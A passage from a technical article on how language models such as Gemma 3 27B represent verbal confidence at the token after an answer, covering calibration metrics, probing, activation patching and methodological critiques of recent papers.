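# Reading and causally patching confidence representations at the post-answer token in language models

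## What a confidence signal after the answer would be

After a language model answers a question, a user can ask how likely the answer is to be correct, and the model will reply with a number or a phrase such as "almost certain", which researchers call verbal confidence. Most commercial models do not expose the probabilities behind their text, so verbal confidence is one of the few estimates of uncertainty a user can get.

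How a model arrives at the rating is less clear. It might work the rating out when asked, or it might already have assessed the answer while finishing it and then look up the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) argue that models look up a stored assessment, and that it is stored at the line break right after the answer. The reason for looking there has to do with how a transformer, the standard design for language models, moves information around.

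### Tokens, layers and the one-way mask

A language model reads text as tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, the open-weight Google model on which Kumaran and colleagues ran most of their experiments, has 62 layers. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector for token *i* after layer *ℓ* is

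$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the output of the layer's attention step and *m* is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Each layer adds these outputs to a running sum, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a vector called a residual stream activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

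The MLP processes each token's vector separately. Attention adds a weighted mix of information from other tokens' vectors, and it is the only step that moves information between positions. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the attention weight from each token to every later token to zero, so a token can't use information from the tokens after it.

The main prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used opens with a line telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave before. The question, the answer and a line break follow. The rating instructions come after the line break. They run to more than a hundred tokens and end in a colon, after which the model states its confidence. The line break is the post-answer token, and the colon is the final prompt token. Deleting the rating instructions, or replacing them with a request for a poem, would not change the activations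 at the line break. The model therefore computed any information those activations hold about the answer's quality without access to the rating instructions.

The mask keeps the post-answer token from attending to the request, but the model could still predict that one is coming. A prompt that opens by presenting an earlier answer suggests that some sort of review will follow, and a model trained on a lot of similar text might compute confidence in anticipation. We can therefore conclude that the confidence signal is computed before the request, but showing that it is computed whenever the model answers anything would require prompts without that hint.

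### Measuring confidence

In the main prompt the model picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Kumaran and colleagues convert each class to its midpoint, so "Highly likely" (0.8–0.9) counts as 0.85.

Log-probability confidence needs no question to the model at all. It comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's own tokens as it wrote them. The usual summary is the mean

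$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{everything before } t_i)$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Their logarithms are −0.105 and −0.916, the mean is −0.51, and exponentiating the mean gives a typical probability of 0.6 per token. Dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they are long.

Three measures recur throughout this literature. The first two grade a confidence score against the truth, and they grade different things.

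AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. If three correct answers have scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.65, and two incorrect ones have 0.75 and 0.35, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

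Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Suppose a model rates 80 answers at 0.95 and gets 68 of them right (85%), and rates 20 at 0.55 and gets 7 right (35%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12.

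A model that answers 77% of questions correctly and rates every answer at 0.77 is perfectly calibrated (ECE of zero), but its ratings can't separate correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.5). Real models show a milder form of this gap between calibration and discrimination. On 7,858 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, of which Gemma answered 77.4% correctly, its verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, was better calibrated (ECE of 0.06) but discriminated less well (AUROC of 0.65). Gemma's mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.75, so it separated correct from wrong answers slightly better than Gemma's verbal confidence did.

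Cross-validated R² measures how well a quantity is predicted, here usually the model's rating from its activations. It is one minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared differences between the true values and their mean. Suppose four trials have ratings of 0.95, 0.85, 0.35 and 0.25. Predictions of 0.85, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.35 are each off by 0.1, so R² is 1 − 0.04/0.37, or about 0.89. Predicting the mean every time gives an R² of zero. "Cross-validated" means the researchers fit the predictor on some trials and score it on others. This is essential with activations because a vector with thousands of entries can fit almost any small set of ratings by chance.

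A high R² here says nothing about correctness. A predictor could match a model's ratings perfectly while the ratings themselves were nonsense.

### When the model computes the rating

Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under cached retrieval, the model evaluates its answer as it completes it, stores the result, and retrieves it when a confidence rating is requested. Under just-in-time computation, nothing resembling a confidence judgement exists until the final prompt token, where the model computes a rating from features of the question and the answer. The hypotheses make different predictions about the post-answer token and the final prompt token.

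| | Post-answer token | Final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Cached retrieval | Holds a confidence signal. Altering it shifts the rating, with the effect at earlier layers. | Fetches the stored signal. Altering it shifts the rating at later layers, and cutting its attention to the question and answer does little. |
| Just-in-time computation | May hold information about the answer but no confidence signal. Altering it should not shift the rating. | Computes the rating. Altering it shifts the rating, and cutting its attention to the question and answer should spoil it. |

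Both hypotheses predict an effect at the final prompt token, so an effect there does not distinguish between them. The test therefore depends on the post-answer token and the order of the layers.

The just-in-time prediction for the post-answer token is less firm than it looks in the table. The line break might hold a compressed copy of the answer, which the model uses later to work out a rating. Intervening on the line break would then shift the rating even though no confidence was stored there. A shift alone can't show whether the token stores a confidence judgment or only the evidence for one, and much of the later experimental work tries to distinguish the two.

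A third possibility, between the two hypotheses, is that the model could evaluate its answer while processing the rating instructions, which fill a hundred or so tokens between the line break and the colon. The two hypotheses are also compatible with each other. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway in the settings they studied, and allow that other pathways may contribute.

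### What the rating reflects

The other question is whether the confidence signal reflects how easily the model produced the answer or an evaluation of the answer itself. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) develops a version of this distinction for human decisions.

They imagine a person deciding whether something on a screen moves left (*d* = −1) or right (*d* = 1). The person has a noisy internal impression, X_act, drawn from a normal distribution around *d* with variance σ², and answers "right" whenever X_act is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the answer matches the world. In a first-order model, the same impression produces both the answer and the confidence. With both directions equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

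$$P(d=1 \mid X_{act}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2X_{act}/\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose the motion is leftward, σ is 1, and noise pushes the impression to +0.05. The person wrongly answers "right" with confidence 0.52, which is close to 0.5, the lowest value the model permits. Any impression that would take confidence in "right" below 0.5 would have produced the answer "left" instead. A first-order system can therefore be unsure of the choice it has just made, but it can never conclude that the choice was probably wrong.

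A second-order model bases confidence on a separate impression, X_conf, which correlates with X_act to a degree ρ. It is like having your answer rated by a colleague who watched the same screen with their own noise. If both impressions have σ = 1 and are uncorrelated, and X_conf is −1.2, confidence in the answer "right" drops to about 0.32, so the system detects a likely error in its own answer. As ρ approaches 1 with equal noise, the two impressions become identical and the model reduces to the first-order case.

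Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate "postdecisional" model, in which confidence uses the original impression plus evidence that arrived after the choice. This model can also detect errors, but the full second-order model differs by treating the person's own answer as evidence. In one of their simulations, confidence was near 0.7 rather than 0.5 when X_conf was exactly zero, because a competent decider's answers are usually right. Human data give this some support. In the two experiments of *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people judged their own accuracy more efficiently when they had information about their response, but the predicted drop in overall confidence appeared in only one.

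Kumaran and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, verbal confidence is a readout of the token log-probabilities, the signal that selected the answer. On a second-order account, it comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The distinction carries over naturally in one respect, because the answer tokens become part of the model's input once it has written them. At the line break, the model can therefore use its own "action" as evidence, as Fleming and Daw's decider does.

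The correspondence is loose in other respects. The log-probabilities of the chosen tokens only summarize the generation signal. They leave out, for example, how the remaining probability was spread over rival answers. A rating that drew on that spread would still be essentially first-order, yet it would correlate poorly with the log-probabilities. The postdecisional case also has no clear counterpart in the two-way split, although a language model that keeps processing the same evidence after answering would seem to fit that case. So a rating that log-probabilities predict badly is evidence against the simplest first-order account, but it doesn't establish a second-order one. Error detection would be stronger evidence against a pure readout, but it is also compatible with the postdecisional model.

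### Precedents for storage at an intermediate token

The idea that a model stores a result at one token and retrieves it at a later one predates the work on confidence. Geva and colleagues studied how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used the activation at the subject's last token to rank the vocabulary, then counted how many of the top 50 tokens were on a list of words associated with that subject. In the middle and upper layers, the share rose to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The model then retrieved the relevant attribute at the last token of the incomplete sentence. When the researchers blocked attention from that token to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right completion fell by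 up to 60%.

In a sentence of that form, the subject comes before the relation, so the model gathers facts about Beats Music before it processes the words "is owned by". Cached retrieval would involve the same order of events for confidence. The parallel is limited because facts about a company are learned and can be recalled, whereas confidence is a judgement on one particular pairing of question and answer.

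Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) showed in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a model can also store information at punctuation. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then had it predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They replaced activations with those from a story with the preferences reversed. Replacing activations at the phrases but not at the commas after them reduced the model's preference for the right word by 38%, and replacing them only at the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37%. Punctuation mattered more as distance grew. Full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no irrelevant text added, and 1.15 times after 22 tokens of it. They named this pattern the summarization motif. On this evidence, one would expect the same pattern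 when a rating request comes a hundred tokens after the answer.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found something closer to confidence. They had LLaMA-2-13B label statements as true or false, then copied activations one at a time from a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada") into a false one about Chicago. Apart from those at the city name and the end of the prompt, the activations that affected the label were at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. The largest LLaMA-2 model showed this pattern less consistently.

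The punctuation mark is the cleaner of those two positions. At the last word, Marks and Tegmark sometimes found that activations clustered by word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains that if every statement ends in a full stop, the final token is identical in the true and false versions, so any difference in its activations must come from elsewhere in the sentence. Kumaran and colleagues leave the last answer token out of most of their analyses for a similar reason. Interventions at that token do change the confidence rating, but the token is part of the answer being judged.

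Later studies tested how much information about the preceding text a punctuation token holds. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's activations. It did best with determiners and punctuation and worst with nouns. They also deleted punctuation from benchmark questions, which lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the MMLU exam only from 0.430 to 0.419. Deletion also makes the text itself odd, so the drop is weak evidence about what the punctuation tokens stored. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a decoder that received only the full stop's activation from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, reconstructed complex sentences with an accuracy of 0.71.

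This makes it plausible that the model stores a confidence judgment after the answer. But it also means that the line break probably carries much of the answer's content, and one could mistake that stored evidence for a stored judgment.

### Decodable, able to change the output, and in use

"The model stores its confidence at the line break" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of test.

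On the weakest reading, the signal is decodable, meaning that someone with access to the activations can predict the confidence rating from them. Obscure questions get lower ratings, so an activation that encodes only how obscure the topic is will predict the rating to some extent. Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence even at the token just after the line break, where their interventions had no effect on the model's output.

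A confidence signal after the answer can mean an activation at the post-answer token that is able to change the model's confidence rating. To test this, researchers alter the activation, or restore it after damaging the answer, and check whether the rating changes accordingly. If it does, later layers respond to the information at that token when researchers intervene. They may not do so in an undisturbed run, where the same information may reach the final prompt token by another route.

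It can also mean that the model normally relies on the signal. Researchers can test this by removing the trial-specific part of the activation and checking whether the rating gets worse. If it does, the model was using that activation, but otherwise the result is ambiguous because the model could have used a second copy of the signal elsewhere.

How far the last two readings diverge can vary between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested whether punctuation alone was enough for a model to answer a question, and whether the model failed without it. Both were true in GPT-2's later layers. In a Gemma model, punctuation was enough at layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both enough and necessary at any layer. Kumaran and colleagues did most of their work on confidence in the Gemma family, so a successful restoration at the line break can't replace a removal test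 there.

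## Preparing the prompt, the token positions and the trials

Removal and restoration tests compare activations at one position across hundreds of trials, so they need a prompt with a fixed layout. Kumaran and colleagues get this by splitting the task into two passes. In the first, Gemma 3 27B answers a TriviaQA question, always choosing the most probable next token. In the second, the researchers paste the question and Gemma's answer into a new prompt and instruct the model to give a rating without reasoning or explanation. They intervene during this second pass. Because the model can't reason in writing, any assessment has to take place in its activations.

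### Three rating prompts

The main prompt, which has ten classes, is adapted from one in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), where models reasoned before rating their confidence. In the original, the lowest and highest classes, "Almost no chance" and "Almost certain", began with the same word, as did "Highly unlikely" and "Highly likely". Kumaran and colleagues changed "Almost no chance" to "No chance" and "Highly unlikely" to "Really unlikely" so that every class starts with a different token.

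They needed this because they run the prompt through the model once and read the rating from the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. With the original names, "Almost" could be the top token whether the model was nearly sure it was right or nearly sure it was wrong. An intervention that moved the rating from one end of the scale to the other would then register as no change.

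Anyone writing their own labels has to check that each one starts with a different token, since a tokeniser can split two different words so that they share a first token. Kumaran and colleagues also confirmed that the top token in the single pass matched what the model wrote when it generated text.

The second prompt asks for an integer from 0 to 100, to test whether the findings hold in a different format. Its output is harder to analyse because Gemma writes a number like 95 as two tokens. The second digit depends on the first, so any effect on it combines the intervention's direct effect with its effect through the first digit. The first digit alone is a coarse measure, because 10 and 100 both begin with 1. The prompt also tells the model not to put a space before the number, since the first token could then be the space instead of the first digit.

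The third prompt asks for a single digit from 0 to 9 and puts only a short instruction between the line break and the final colon. The researchers wrote it for attention blocking, in which they cut the attention from one token to another. In the ten-class prompt, information from the line break can reach the final colon through any of the roughly one hundred tokens in between, so cutting the direct link might have no effect even if the model relies on the line break.

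| Prompt | Output | ECE | AUROC | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | A phrase with a unique first token | 0.12 | 0.71 | 7,858 | Main experiments |
| 0 to 100 | One to three digits | 0.16 | 0.73 | 8,008 | Checking another format |
| 0 to 9 | One digit | 0.17 | 0.68 | 2,000 | Attention blocking |

All three prompts open with the same sentence about an earlier answer, and Kumaran and colleagues did not test paraphrases within a format. Agreement between the prompts is good evidence that a result doesn't depend on the rating scale, but the result could still depend on the opening sentence.

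Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right on the main prompt, and its baseline there is ordinary. Yoon and colleagues tested four non-reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. ECE ranged from 0.08 to 0.21 and AUROC from 0.65 to 0.77, although those models had reasoned before giving a rating. Their calibration also generally got worse when the researchers asked for only a number, as Gemma's did.

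GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, so the accuracy figure depends on its grading. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used the larger GPT-4o, which agreed with exact string matching on 93.2% of Gemma's first answers. Gemma gave its answer and rating in a single pass in that study, and its baseline was similar, with 75.5% correct on 7,227 questions, an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.74. Pasting the answer into a second prompt therefore doesn't seem to make the ratings much better or worse overall.

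### Finding the post-answer token

One TriviaQA question asks for the name of a hare's nest, and the answer is "form". In the main prompt, "**Answer**: form" is then followed by a line break and "Classify your confidence". A program has to find that line break in every trial, although questions and answers vary in length.

The safest way to find the post-answer token is to tokenise the complete prompt and use the tokeniser's character offsets, which give each token's start and end in the text. The post-answer token is the first one that starts at or after the character where the answer ends. Searching for the first line break fails because the prompt has earlier ones after its opening sentence and the question. Tokenising the answer separately and counting its tokens can also fail, because many tokenisers treat a word differently when a space comes before it.

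Tokenisers can also merge two line breaks in a row into one token, and Qwen 2.5's can merge a full stop with the line break that follows it. If the answer is "Washington, D.C.", the token that contains the line break may then also contain the answer's final full stop, and averaging it with plain line breaks from other trials mixes two different inputs. A researcher should decode the chosen token in every trial and drop or reformat any trial where it isn't the expected line break. The next token needs the same check because it is the main control.

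The last answer token is a poor substitute for the post-answer token because it is part of the answer, such as "form" in one trial and "Denmark" in another. Restoring its activation after corrupting the answer would put a piece of the answer back, so the experiment couldn't separate a stored judgement from the answer itself. The token may still hold a confidence signal, since Kumaran and colleagues found that steering (adding a chosen direction to an activation) changed the rating when applied at the last answer token but not at the first.

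### Comparison positions

An effect at the line break is informative only if other positions show a different pattern. Kumaran and colleagues use the following positions, though not all in every experiment.

| Position | Location in the main prompt | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token control | First token of the rating instructions | Sits beside the line break and can attend to all the same text |
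| Final prompt token | The closing colon | The model produces the rating here |
| First confidence colon | The colon before the placeholder for the class name | Same punctuation as the final prompt token, but no rating is due yet |
| Class-name tokens | First token of each class in the list | Show how widely decodable information spreads |
| First and last answer tokens | The answer | Show where in the answer an effect starts |
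| Pre-answer token | The colon before the answer | Its activation produces the first answer token when the model answers |
| Third question token | Near the start of the question | The model has almost nothing to assess yet |

The next-token control is the most useful of these. If any disturbance near the answer could disrupt the rating, a disturbance one token later should disrupt it too.

Comparing the post-answer token with the pre-answer token helps test whether the rating draws on the state that generated the answer. The comparison is fair because activations at the pre-answer token can also affect behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that steering Gemma at this position changed how often it declined to answer multiple-choice questions.

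Researchers also have to choose which layers to test. For steering and other experiments, Kumaran and colleagues sampled every layer from 20 to 35, but only layers 0, 10, 15, 40, 50 and 61 outside that range. They can therefore locate a peak at layer 25 quite precisely, but could easily miss a narrow one at layer 45.

### Choosing the trials

If researchers built an intervention from the same trials they tested it on, quirks of those trials could look like a general effect. For steering, Kumaran and colleagues collected activations on 3,000 questions they kept out of the test. They averaged the activations from 25 trials that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average from 25 that it rated "No chance". They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the resulting direction can't just separate right answers from wrong ones. They then steered on 200 other questions,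 half from the top three confidence classes and half from the bottom three.

Corrupting the answer and removing an activation both involve replacing the original with an average. The researchers computed each average over 100 calibration trials, again separate from the test trials, with 50 high confidence ratings and 50 low ones. Gemma rates most of its answers highly, so an average over randomly chosen trials would lean towards high confidence. Substituting that average could raise the ratings, when the aim was only to remove information.

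The same lean toward high confidence makes low-confidence trials scarce. For the experiments that swap activations between trials, the researchers wanted 400 low-confidence trials but had only 221, so they sampled with replacement. If each draw was equally likely to pick any trial, the 400 would contain about 185 distinct ones, and error bars that treated all 400 as independent would be too narrow. Low-confidence trials are even scarcer for models whose ratings bunch at the top of the scale. Qwen 2.5 7B avoids both ends of the scale, so the researchers had to contrast "Unlikely" with "Likely", whose midpoints are only 0.3 apart.

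Wording is another possible confound, because if low-confidence answers contained "maybe" or "perhaps", a direction built from them might capture hedging instead of confidence. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini check the answers, which were usually a few tokens long, and it found no hedging. When they moved activations between trials, they also matched the trials on question and answer length.

### Whether replaying the answer gives the same activation

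A drawback of working in the rating prompt is that Gemma reads its answer there instead of writing it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because a transformer's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so replaying the answer gives "the exact same representation" at the line break as generating it.

The principle applies only when all the text before the line break is identical, and here it wasn't. The answering prompt opened with the confidence instructions, while the rating prompt opened with the sentence about an earlier answer and put the instructions after the line break. The activations at the two line breaks are therefore not guaranteed to match.

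The ratings from the two passes correlate at 0.63, so one accounts for about 40% of the variance in the other. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence is relatively stable. However, a model that always picks its most probable token should give the same rating every time it receives the same text, so the difference between the ratings must come almost entirely from the change in wording and order. We can't tell from the correlation how much of that difference arises at the line break, because the text after the line break also differs.

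The researchers selected the 200 high-confidence trials for their restoration experiment using ratings from the answering pass, but Gemma may have rated some of those answers lower in the prompt where they intervened. Selecting trials by the ratings from the prompt under study would be better.

Even identical text can give different numbers. When a model generates text, it usually caches the attention vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that running a model with this cache adds numbers in a different order than running it without, and that in 16-bit arithmetic the resulting rounding errors are sometimes large enough to change the next token. In Gemma, the discrepancy built up evenly across the layers. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic eliminated the changed tokens. Rounding is a much smaller concern here than the change in prompt.

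The mismatch limits the claim that confidence arises automatically. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it emerges during answer generation, before the model has information that a rating will follow. But Gemma had the rating instructions from the start of the answering pass. In the rating pass, it was reading a finished answer, after an opening sentence that hints at a review. The hint is mild, since it doesn't mention confidence. It would be a little surprising if the signal disappeared without it, but that is a guess until someone runs the comparison.

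Existing studies already use parts of a cleaner design. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a multiple-choice prompt that asks for a single digit and doesn't mention confidence, then requests the rating separately. In their error-detection work, Kumaran and colleagues start the second prompt with the question, without first announcing an earlier answer. However, that prompt still labels the answer "Your answer", and they told the model to rate its confidence in the answering prompt.

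A full version would ask only the question, let the model answer, and keep the exact tokens of both. The researcher would then add a line break and the rating request to that same text. Everything up to the end of the answer would be identical in the two runs, and none of it would mention confidence or a review. Chat models end an answer with a marker that closes their turn, so the researcher would have to treat that marker as the post-answer token or insert a line break before it.

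An experiment could then present the same questions and answers with no opening text, after the sentence about an earlier answer, and after the full rating instructions. If restoring the activation at the line break worked equally well in all three cases, the case for automatic computation would be much stronger. If it worked only in the second and third, the model would seem to assess its answers when the opening text implies a review.

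Comparing the activations directly would be of limited use. Kumaran and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction, between line-break activations from different trials. For most pairs it was already between 0.998 and 1.000. Two openings could therefore produce nearly parallel activations that still differed in everything relevant to the rating. A better test would be to fit a predictor of the ratings under one opening and check whether it works under another.

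## Reading confidence with linear probes

A linear probe predicts a known quantity, such as the model's confidence rating, from an activation. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher fits the weights so that the sum matches the known quantity. Because probes take little compute, researchers usually use them to map where information about confidence is present in the model before they try any intervention.

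### Fitting a probe

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every combination of layer and token position. For one combination, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the rating prompt on 3,000 TriviaQA trials and save the activation at the chosen token after the chosen layer. In Gemma 3 27B, each activation has 5,376 entries.
2. Standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all entries are on the same scale.
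3. Split the trials into five groups of 600, known as folds.
4. Fit the probe on four folds and use it to predict the fifth. Repeat this until every trial has a prediction from a probe that was fitted without it.
5. Score the predictions, then compare the scores across layers and positions.

Strictly, the means and standard deviations in step 2 should come from the four training folds only. Computing them from all the trials does little harm, since the calculation doesn't use the ratings.

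The type of regression depends on the target. For the stated rating, Kumaran and colleagues used ridge regression on the class midpoints and reported R². For whether the answer was correct, they used logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, and reported AUROC:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top z + b)}}$$

Here *z* is the standardised activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant.

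A correctness probe can't replace a rating probe. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that three open-weight models encoded both calibration and verbal confidence linearly, but in orthogonal directions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes a similar separation between correctness and the model's later decision to withhold its answer, measured at the post-answer token.

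Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions are almost orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.01, so noise in the fitted weights pushes the cosine between any two probes towards zero. A useful check is to fit two probes for the same target on separate halves of the trials. If the cosine between those two is also low, a low cosine between the rating and correctness probes is only weak evidence that the model represents the two differently.

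### Why the penalty matters

Ridge regression finds the weights and constant that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - b - w^\top z_i\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j^2$$

where *y* is the rating, *N* is the number of training trials and *p* is the number of entries in an activation. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

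Each probe has 5,376 weights but only 2,400 training trials. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights will normally reproduce every training rating exactly, even if the ratings were shuffled at random. Many of these sets predict new trials badly.

How much a given α helps depends on how much the activations vary. Statisticians can split that variation into perpendicular principal directions, some strong and some weak. If *d*² is the sum of the squared training values along one of them, ridge regression multiplies the weight that an unpenalised fit would give that direction by

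$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+\alpha}$$

After standardisation, the squared entries of the training activations add up to 2,400 × 5,376, or about 12.9 million. This total is spread over at most 2,399 principal directions, so the average *d*² is about 5,400. With α = 1, an average direction keeps 99.98% of its weight, and a direction with a hundredth of the average variation keeps 98%. With α = 5,000, they would keep 52% and 1%.

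The weak directions cause most of the overfitting. Activations hardly vary along them, so the unpenalised fit can match a chance correlation with the ratings only by using very large weights, which add noise to every new prediction. A strong penalty shrinks the weights along the weak directions almost to zero while keeping much of the weight along the strong ones.

Researchers should therefore tune α, without looking at the test trials. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a good example with correctness probes. It first compresses the activations to a smaller number of components, then chooses that number and the penalty by cross-validation on training and validation questions only. The folds are grouped by question, so answers to the same question always fall on the same side of a split.

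### Comparing activations with log-probabilities

A probe could predict ratings well just because the activations hold the answer's log-probabilities, and the ratings depend on those. Variance partitioning tests this by fitting three regressions to the same ratings: one on the activations, one on a baseline of log-probability summaries, and one on both together. The variance that only the activations explain is

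$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = \max\left(0,\; R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Kumaran and colleagues used the mean log-probability as the baseline and added five other summaries of the answer's tokens. They fitted each summary alone and then all six together.

| Log-probability summary | Cross-validated R² for the rating |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.101 |
| Mean | 0.084 |
| First answer token | 0.070 |
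| Variance | 0.051 |
| Last answer token | 0.039 |
| Maximum | 0.025 |
| All six together | 0.100 |

The six log-probability statistics together do no better than the minimum alone. This is unsurprising, since the answers are only a few tokens long. When an answer is a single token, its mean, minimum, maximum, first and last log-probabilities are equal, and the variance is zero.

Adding activations at the line break to the regression raises R² by 0.38 at about layer 40, from 0.10 for the baseline to about 0.48. The baseline's low score shows that the ratings are not simply a weighted sum of these six summaries. The gain from the activations is evidence that much of the remaining variation is systematic and that a linear probe can find it at the line break.

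The comparison may favour the activations, because they come from the rating prompt while the log-probabilities come from the earlier answering prompt. An answer's probability depends on the prompt around it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) had models answer each question under two prompts. The two answers scored within 0.01 of each other in a bare context, but in the answer slot of the confidence prompt, the answer the model had written there scored 0.187 higher than the other.

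The mismatch probably doesn't explain the weak baseline, though. Gemma also gave a rating in the answering pass, and the mean log-probability from that pass explained only 4.9% of that rating's variance, compared with 8.4% for the rating from the second prompt. Still, it would be easy to rescore each answer's tokens inside the rating prompt and add the results to the baseline.

### Two different values of R²

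Kumaran and colleagues also report an R² of about 0.75 for predicting ratings from activations, in an analysis comparing the line break with the pre-answer token. This is about twice the 0.38 from variance partitioning, and the difference needs explaining.

Part of the gap between 0.38 and 0.75 comes from how the two figures are defined. The main text presents 0.38 as all the variance that the activations explain, but the appendix defines it as the variance unique to them. The 0.75 is an ordinary R² with no baseline subtracted, so it is better compared with the combined regression's 0.48. That regression adds six columns to the activations' 5,376, which is unlikely to change the score much, so the activations alone should also score near 0.48. That leaves a gap of about 0.27.

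The two analyses also used different penalties. Variance partitioning used α = 1, which is almost no penalty by the arithmetic above. The probe would have fit its training ratings nearly perfectly, including their noise, and lost accuracy on new trials. For the other analysis, the researchers chose the penalty that worked best at the pre-answer token and also used it for the line break and the next-token control. Because they didn't tune it to the line break, the tuning can't have inflated the line break's score by much.

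The penalty is therefore the most likely explanation for the remaining gap, but the paper doesn't report the tuned value of α or the score of the same activations under both penalties. Differences in the trials could also contribute. Fitting both analyses on identical folds over a range of penalties, from about 1 to 100,000, would settle the question. In their later study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues used a much stronger penalty for their logistic probes (C = 0.001, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty).

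If the penalty is responsible, the activations add more than the paper claims. An R² of 0.75 would be about 0.65 above the baseline's 0.10. An R² that high is plausible because only the question and answer can make Gemma's ratings differ. The rating instructions are the same in every trial, and Gemma picks its most probable class.

The weak penalty matters more for comparisons between layers and positions. How much a probe overfits depends on how the activations vary, which can change from one layer to the next, so the peak at layer 40 might move under a better penalty. When overfitting makes the combined regression worse than the baseline, the formula for unique R² turns the negative result into zero. A score of zero could mean that the activations held no extra information, or that the probe was too noisy to detect it.

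### What could explain the remaining variance

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra variance as a sign of "a more sophisticated evaluation about question-answer fit". This is possible, but the six summaries are a narrow baseline, and there are at least three other possible explanations.

The ratings could depend nonlinearly on the log-probabilities. An answer's log-probability drops by 2.3 when its probability falls from 1 to 0.1, and by another 2.3 when it falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A linear readout has to lower the rating by the same amount both times, but a model might lower it sharply the first time and hardly at all the second, when the rating is already near the bottom of the scale. A linear regression on the six summaries also cannot represent a rule such as "rate the answer low only if the first and last tokens were both unlikely". Fitting decision trees to the same summaries would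 test for both kinds of nonlinearity.

The ratings could also track how consistently the model would give the same answer if it answered many times. Suppose a model splits its probability between "JFK", "Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy". Each string has a modest log-probability, even though the model almost never names anyone else. Sampling can reveal this consistency when the log-probability of a single string doesn't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets derived from ten sampled answers per question, and describes this signal as richer than the entropy of a single pass. Someone repeating the variance partitioning could sample ten answers per question and include in the baseline the share that agree with the original answer. If the activations then explained little additional variance, the line break would hold a summary of the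 model's answer distribution, which is much closer to a first-order signal.

Question difficulty is probably the most serious rival explanation. *CALIBER* (2026), which concerns confidence in reasoning models, separates two quantities. With *x* for the prompt, *z* for the reasoning, *ŷ* for the answer and *c* = 1 for a correct answer, they are

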